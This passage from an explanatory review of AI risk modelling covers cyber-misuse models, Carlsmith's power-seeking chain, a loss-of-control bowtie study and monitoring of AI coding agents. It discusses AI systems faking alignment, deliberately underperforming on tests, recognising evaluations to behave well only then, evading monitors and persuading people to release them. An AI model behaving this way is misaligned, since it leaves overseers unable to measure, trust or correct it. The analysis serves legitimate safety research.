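Suppose the baseline number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be from 1 to 40. The mean is 13.5. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, with a range of 8 to 14. This lowers the mean to 11 and the calculated risk by almost a fifth, even though the expert thinks AI will attract more gangs. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

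The human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without looking at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

### The false numbers test

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice wrong values in a baseline model. They changed three of its twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the model to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. They had raised one step from 50% to 85%, which the expert called a little high, suggesting 60% instead. They had raised another from 70% to 90%, which the expert also found a little high. They had lowered the third from 90% to 25%, but the expert did not expect that step to be much of an obstacle.

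This is encouraging but weak evidence. Murray and colleagues had warned the expert that some values might be false, and most of the changes were large. They report the expert's comments on the three false values but don't say whether the expert also objected to any of the nine genuine ones. The test also covered only the baseline, where specialists have experience to draw on, not the estimates about AI.

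The false values would have multiplied the final probability by 1.7, 1.29 and 0.28, or about 0.6 overall. This shows one advantage of a model over a single number, because a reviewer who saw only the final probability would have had little reason to question a change of that size.

The tests of the simulated experts mostly measured consistency. Their estimates rose with the ability of the attacker and fell with the strength of the defences. The estimated uplift differed by at most 3.6 percentage points depending on whether the modellers described the same AI systems by their Cybench or BountyBench results. In an earlier study, the simulated experts' estimates had closely followed those of one of two human groups. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

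### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues set every leak term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every route. Their choice of scenarios also leaves out routes, because it favours attacks that have been common before. They think this is reasonable for a twelve-month forecast, since new kinds of attack are likely to be a small part of the risk over that period. It is much less reasonable for forecasting catastrophe, because there has not yet been an AI-enabled catastrophe to include. The estimates also describe average losses, and experts who think about averages may give too little weight to a rare but enormous loss.

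The sum of the nine scenarios could be higher or lower than the true total risk. It is a lower bound only if the estimates within each scenario are not too high, and several assumptions push those estimates up. The models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system and that no safeguard stops them. They also keep defences fixed, although defenders can use AI as well.

The models also leave out most dependencies between their variables. If an attack became easier, more gangs would presumably attempt it, but the models treat the number of gangs and the chance of success as unrelated. They also leave out the link between the steps of an attack, although a company that lets intruders through the first steps is probably badly protected and so more likely to fail at the later ones. An extra variable for the company's defences or the gang's skill could represent this link, but SaferAI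 was not sure that the experts could estimate its effects well enough to improve the result.

Murray and colleagues point out a common cause that could make every estimate in every scenario too low. The models' inputs depend on benchmark results, which may be too low if testers fail to bring out everything a system can do or if the system deliberately performs badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if modellers added it.

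### The workshop and the Bayesian-network proposal

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and three co-authors work at SaferAI, so this is partly the modellers' own view of their field. The paper treats how to structure a model, which risks it should cover and how to validate it as open questions. Jackson, Raman and colleagues think the methods used for reactors and aircraft require engineers to specify in advance how a system can fail, which is not possible for AI systems that can do many kinds of task in open-ended surroundings. They also want independent evaluators, and institutions that keep the models up to date.

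Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with a proposal that some of them had developed for using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. SaferAI also stores its models as Bayesian networks, but with so few links that they work in only one direction, from the AI's abilities to the expected loss. An analyst can't use them to work out what success at one step implies about another. The threshold proposal uses its networks to combine different kinds of evidence, such as tests and reported incidents, and to revise the estimate as more evidence arrives. Its worked example is deceptive email written with the help of AI.

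An invented example shows the kind of reasoning involved. An analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has made such emails much more effective. If it has, the chance of a sharp rise in reported fraud this year is 60%, and if it hasn't, 20%. The rise occurs. The analyst's probability should then increase to

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43

This proposal suits a regulator who wants to watch for warning signs, while SaferAI's suits one who wants to know how much damage to expect. Both need experts to supply most of the numbers. A denser network needs more of these estimates, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

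Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) present a framework that tries to cover the possible dangers more systematically. Assessors work through a list of what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, instead of starting from attacks that people already discuss. They then place each risk in a broad band, which may be about as precise as the evidence allows.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, companies that sign it should model systemic risks as well as estimate them. The risks listed in the Code are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies should use "state of the art" methods, but the Code doesn't define these, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus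 on what they are.

### Measured against the conditions for validation

A validated model needs a justified structure, data for most of its inputs and some outside check. SaferAI's models come closest to meeting the first requirement. Their steps come from a catalogue of what real attackers do, and specialists who reviewed the models could recognise the attacks. But other modellers divide the problem differently. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, splits the risk of self-spreading, destructive software into what attackers are able to do, what they are willing to do and the damage that results. It identifies one very difficult kind of software exploit as the main obstacle to such an attack. Comparing two models of the same attack would be a useful check on both, but SaferAI's nine scenarios don't include an attack of this kind.

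Some data support the baseline inputs, though much less than exist for a reactor's pumps. In the ransomware model, the most likely values imply about 13 technically successful attacks per gang per year. The police and industry figures that Murray and colleagues collected suggest roughly 3 to 6 per partner of a ransomware operation, but a partner may be one person or a whole gang. Data are scarce because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. Companies with better access to data could improve the estimates. Murray and colleagues mention work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents from Google's security teams. The inputs for the effect of AI, which the models are meant to estimate, come almost entirely from the judgment of experts or of language models used in their place, whereas experts in a reactor model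 fill gaps between records.

SaferAI acknowledges that it hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents, and doing so will be difficult even for ordinary crime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* concludes that the data are too incomplete to directly show a gradual increase due to AI, because victims underreport and definitions keep changing. A large increase might still be visible. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware gangs will each make many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security companies to be able to see this. If the attacks don't increase, that would suggest an error in the model, though stronger defences could also be the reason.

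Experiments could provide a cleaner test. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Such trials can check a single step, much as maintenance records check a pump, but only for existing AI systems and for attackers whom researchers can recruit, which excludes state intelligence agencies.

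## Attempts to model loss of control of AI

Criminals already use AI, so a model of misuse can start from police reports. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, has never happened on a catastrophic scale. Modellers therefore have to base their tree of possible events on arguments about how future systems would behave, and they have very few records for estimating its probabilities.

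### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, then asked other researchers to review the argument. The table includes the ten reviewers who gave figures for the same premises, though one gave none for the last.

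| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 10 to 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20 to 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1 to 80% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10 to 95% |
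| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5 to 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50 to 98% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, which is in effect a leak term. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

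The chain counts as a structural model, equivalent to a fault tree with a single AND gate and six inputs. But a reactor's fault tree is based on how its pipes and cables are connected, while Carlsmith based the chain on which uncertainties he thought mattered most. He called the premises "chunks" that felt roughly right to him.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing which premises he had revised. If he changed only the third, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to about 78%. He can't have changed only the first, because even a probability of 100% there would bring the overall estimate to just 8%. Since readers don't know which premises he revised, the new figure is little more useful to them than a direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

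Twelve reviewers gave an overall probability, ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares, who used a shorter chain of premises). The estimates for separate premises show that Thorstad mostly doubted the third and fifth, to which he gave 0.1% and 0.5%. They also show that Daniel Kokotajlo didn't trust the multiplication. His figures for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he was among the reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

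*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the premises to superforecasters. They gave 25%, 5% and 40% for the last three premises and 1% for all six together. These figures are inconsistent, because the last three multiply to 0.5%, and the probability of all six can't be higher than that. A group's combined estimates can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent, but a reader still has to decide whether to believe the estimates for the separate premises or the total. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Part of the difference between 6% and 1% is to be expected, because the 6% covers a longer period and any route to the catastrophe.

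### The same chain with uncertain inputs

Bates, a health economist, argued in 2022 that multiplying single best guesses misjudges the risk. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's chain of steps. The modified chain assumed that human-level AI had been invented, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude AI that people deliberately order to do something catastrophic.

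The respondents also estimated the probability of catastrophe directly, which allows a rare comparison of the two ways of asking. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while multiplying the average estimates for each step gave 18.7%. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the probability into steps gave the lower answer both times, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the gap is modest and nobody knows which answer is closer to the truth.

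Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second and so on, and multiplied them. The central figure was 1.6%, and more than half of the runs gave a risk below 3%. One very low answer pulls the product close to zero, and high answers to the other questions can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 1. Bates concluded that the risk of this kind of catastrophe is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high.

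The 1.6% figure depends on two choices in the analysis that are unrelated to AI. The table shows how the result from the same survey changes with those choices.

| How each run is made | Geometric mean of the odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The first choice is which kind of average to use. If half of all possible worlds have a 0.2% risk of catastrophe and the other half have a 20% risk, a person who doesn't know which kind of world this is should put the probability of catastrophe at 10.1%, the ordinary mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.2%, which may be a reasonable summary of a group of forecasters' views, but the person in this example should still bet on 10.1%. Bates took the simulation method from work on why humans have seen no signs of alien civilisations.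 That work estimated the probability that the number of civilisations is zero, so the spread of the results matters directly. The output of Carlsmith's chain is already a probability, and anyone using it to make a decision should average over its spread.

Mixing different experts' answers within a run can also change the overall probability. If an optimist gives each of six steps 20% and a pessimist gives each 90%, their overall answers are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.8%, because most runs combine some of the optimist's low numbers with some of the pessimist's high ones and describe a view that neither person holds. Murray and colleagues avoided this in their cyber models by taking all the inputs for a run from one expert. Bates acknowledged that mixing is unreliable when answers are correlated, but found only limited correlation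 in the survey. Even so, keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the ordinary mean.

Critics also objected to modeling catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all occur. Long chains tend to give low probabilities, and uncertainty about the steps makes the typical answer lower. Suppose a chain has six steps, and the analyst thinks each is independently equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. The mean probability of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, but the median is 2.0%. If survival instead requires six things to go right, with the same probabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe is 95% and the median is 98%. The same uncertainty therefore lowers the median probability of catastrophe in the first model and raises it in the second.

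The first tree gives 5% and the second gives 95% from the same six probabilities, so better estimates of those probabilities would not settle which tree is right. Bates agreed that the uncertainty about structure deserved its own study, and had tested only small changes, such as merging some of the steps. Soares has argued for the second tree on the grounds that many companies may build dangerous AI and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. Someone who thinks that society usually finds some way to cope will prefer the first.

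### Adding other arguments

A group of modellers later turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive program. Users can enter their own numbers or a reviewer's, and choose how uncertain each one is. When the modellers started from Carlsmith's figures and raised the uncertainty, the median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. They concluded that the lower median did not mean catastrophe was less likely.

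They also added arguments from outside the chain. One is that humans displaced other species because humans were more intelligent, and AI might displace humans in the same way. Others concern how often past predictions of extinction or revolutionary technology were right. The user judges how strongly these arguments suggest a catastrophe and how much weight they deserve, and the program takes a weighted average of their result and the chain's. If the chain gives 5% and the outside arguments give 1%, the answer is 3% with equal weights and 4% if the chain counts three times as much.

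This is a sensible way to handle doubt about the argument itself, much like the formula of Ord and colleagues. But the additions are other reasons to believe or doubt the conclusion, and the program still has only one causal chain. All its numbers come from Carlsmith, his reviewers or the user, so it helps people see what their opinions imply but adds no evidence.

Participants in a workshop on the program found problems with the steps themselves. They imagined AI systems taking over quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, and found that this could happen without first causing $1 trillion in damage. They also found the later premises hard to estimate because their probabilities depend heavily on what else has happened. For example, a dangerous AI system is less likely to succeed if cautious developers already have safe ones that can help with defence, but the fourth premise needs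 a single probability that covers cases with and without such help. An event tree could give these cases separate branches, but someone would then have to estimate the probability of each branch.

### A bowtie filled from the literature

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event. The causes are on the left, each with barriers that might stop it, and the consequences are on the right, with further barriers. In June 2026 a study used this method to calculate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six causes, including AI that improves itself, AI that pretends to share its developers' goals, and deliberate misuse. They are alternatives, so this model has more than one route. The calculation is

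P(loss of control) = sum over causes of P(cause) × P(every barrier against it fails)

The modellers assigned a probability of 0.2 to an AI only pretending to share its developers' goals. The three barriers, with their probabilities of failure, are training the AI to accept correction (0.6), monitoring it (0.5), and alignment methods that keep working as it becomes more capable (0.45). This route therefore contributes 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%. A simulation of all six routes gave a median probability of 12.8%, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%.

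That range is much narrower than anyone's knowledge of the subject justifies. Each input has its own range, but the simulation draws each value independently, so high and low values mostly cancel out. The answer would be about 4% if every input were at the bottom of its range and about 30% if every input were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who are pessimistic about one barrier tend to be pessimistic about the others.

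The assumption that barriers fail independently matters even more. An AI system that is good at deception might get past its training, the monitors and the alignment methods for the same reason. If the three barriers failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, all of them would fail 45% of the time instead of 13.5%, and that route would contribute 9%. Making the same change to all six routes raises the total from about 12% to 38%. The largest effect in the study's own test of the inputs came from moving the probabilities of all six causes to the ends of their ranges, which gave totals of 8.2% and 17.9%. The modellers acknowledged that correlated failures could raise the risk, but did not calculate by how much.

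They took the inputs from books, papers, surveys and websites, often by inference. For example, they put the probability that confining an AI system would fail at 0.6, partly because in role-playing experiments the person playing the AI often persuaded another to let it out. They based the failure probability of alignment methods partly on the 40% Carlsmith gave for his third premise. They noted that the result agreed with expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the inputs came partly from the same literature, including one of the same surveys.

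One clear benefit of writing the model down is that readers can check it. The study gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 and presents it as the severity *if* humans lose control, which suggests that emergency measures would prevent most of the harm. But in the study's formula, the score is already multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together. The reassuring conclusion is therefore mistaken, and nobody could have found the error if the modellers had only stated their opinion.

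The broad probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues use imply much less precision than the bowtie study's estimates, but they are hard to combine. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Bands are therefore most useful for a whole risk or a single step, because multiplying many of them gives a range too wide to be very informative.

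### Looking for unsafe interactions

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided not to calculate a probability in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. One of the four researchers works at SaferAI, which built the cyber models. They write that they didn't extend that method to loss of control because there is no established way to divide the routes into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are too immature to supply the inputs.

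They also set aside fault trees, event trees and bowties. In their view, these trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear initiating event, while people might lose control gradually with every part working as intended. Their point about initiating events is good, but their point about parts is weaker, since a fault tree can include a common cause if the analyst knows about it. The analyst still has to find that cause first, and their methods are meant to help with finding it.

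They studied a smaller event than the catastrophe Carlsmith considered. Their imaginary AI company uses AI agents to write its own software, and loses control when its staff can no longer reliably check, undo or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They based the company's safeguards on documents published by real developers, then applied three methods from other industries.

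The first method checks whether a written plan assigns every safety task to someone. The published documents described how to approve wider use of a model before an audit, but named nobody with the matching power to restrict it. Someone inside the companies may have that power, but outsiders can't verify this.

In the second method, analysts examine each command in the system to find when it could be unsafe. For example, an order to shut down an agent is useless if it arrives after the harm. The order could be late because an alert waits in a queue or approval takes too long, even if every person and component does what the procedure requires.

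Carlucci and colleagues used the third method to look at how small, ordinary changes can combine. One team sets the rules for the programmers, the agents, the code reviewers and the monitors. Under pressure to work faster, it might grant exceptions, drop alerts that never seem to catch anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged while the agents write more code. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would weaken all four safeguards at once. A reactor analyst would call this a common cause, a kind of dependence that the bowtie left out.

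This analysis has a better-justified structure than the other models in this section because it follows an arrangement of people and software that could exist today. But the structure is reconstructed from public descriptions, and other analysts might have drawn it differently. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest some of the hazards, and they present the results as candidates to investigate. They also warn that the third method assumes everyone is trying to do the job properly. An AI system that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors would violate that assumption, and this is the case Carlsmith worries about most.

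### Which inputs can anyone measure?

The coding company suggests a short event tree with some measurable inputs. The expected number of harmful changes that get through each month is

sessions × P(agent attempts harm) × P(monitor misses it or reacts too late) × P(reviewer approves it)

In an invented example, a company's AI agents run a million sessions a month and attempt a harmful change in one of every 100,000. A monitor misses 10% of harmful changes, and a reviewer approves 20% of them. Multiplying these figures gives 0.2 harmful changes a month, or one every five months. The company can measure the last two probabilities by planting harmful code and counting how much gets through, much as a reactor operator tests pumps. It would need to test the monitor and the reviewer together, because reviewers usually see the agent's own explanation of its code, and a persuasive explanation might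 mislead the monitor too. If the reviewer approved everything the monitor missed, one harmful change would get through every month.

How often agents attempt harm is harder to measure. Tests published in 2026 report how often particular models misbehaved in particular scenarios, which resembles the failure rate of a pump, but measuring rare behaviour requires very large samples. If a model never misbehaves in 10,000 tests, the rule of 3/n puts the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at 3 in 10,000. At that limit, there would be 300 attempts per month in the example instead of ten.

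Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small samples to rare behaviour. They estimate how likely a model is to produce the behaviour on each prompt in a test, even if that is too unlikely to show up in a few tries. The highest of these probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so an analyst can forecast the worst cases among many more prompts than anyone has tested. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The forecast for a model holds only if the later prompts resemble the tested ones and the model stays the same.

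Analysts can pool decades of records on pumps, but a company may replace an AI model within months, and the new one may behave differently even if it has a similar name. Carlucci and colleagues point out that engineers adjust safety monitors to the old model, so a new one creates a sudden gap between what the agents can do and what the monitors can detect.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the rest. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.1%, while the rate in real use, where there is no test to recognise, could be 1%. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero whatever it did elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. The usual statistics for component failures don't account for it,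 because components such as pumps can't recognise a test. Tests can also overstate the rate, because testers often design scenarios that tempt a model more strongly than ordinary work would.

Even with perfect rates, the tree would stop at a harmful change in one company's software. A lasting loss of control would take several more steps, for which there are no comparable tests. If companies collected and shared records of serious incidents, those records could eventually help, as near misses did for reactors.

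### Developers' risk reports and safety cases

AI developers have better access to this kind of data than anyone else. California's law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Anthropic also published risk reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and Carlucci and colleagues cite both.

Carlucci and colleagues found more than they had expected in developers' public frameworks, risk reports and descriptions of monitoring, enough to sketch who controls what and to identify plausible hazards. But estimating severity and likelihood as other safety-critical industries do requires records of how often things go wrong and models of the consequences, which the developers haven't made public. The researchers did not even rank the hazards, because numbers based on the public record alone would give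 "a false impression of quantitative grounding". An outsider can't calculate a probability of loss of control from these documents, and if a developer stated one, readers would have to take most of the inputs on trust.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can look like a fault tree, with a main claim at the top and supporting claims below, but the links are inferences instead of physical events. A developer might argue that a model isn't capable of causing a certain harm, or that the safeguards would stop it if it tried. The developer can make either argument without estimating the probability of catastrophe. The US Navy's submarine programme similarly relies on measurements and test results instead of a PRA. But a safety case for one model in one use gives little information about the total risk from many models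 and companies over decades, which Carlsmith was trying to estimate.

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for regular operating figures as well as written frameworks. The figures would include the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the safety rules. Some of these figures could help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only totals and giving the details to an auditor in confidence. With several years of figures, an auditor could see whether the safeguards were weakening and estimate some of the terms in the short event tree. The auditor would still have to judge how often an agent attempts harm and what follows if it succeeds.
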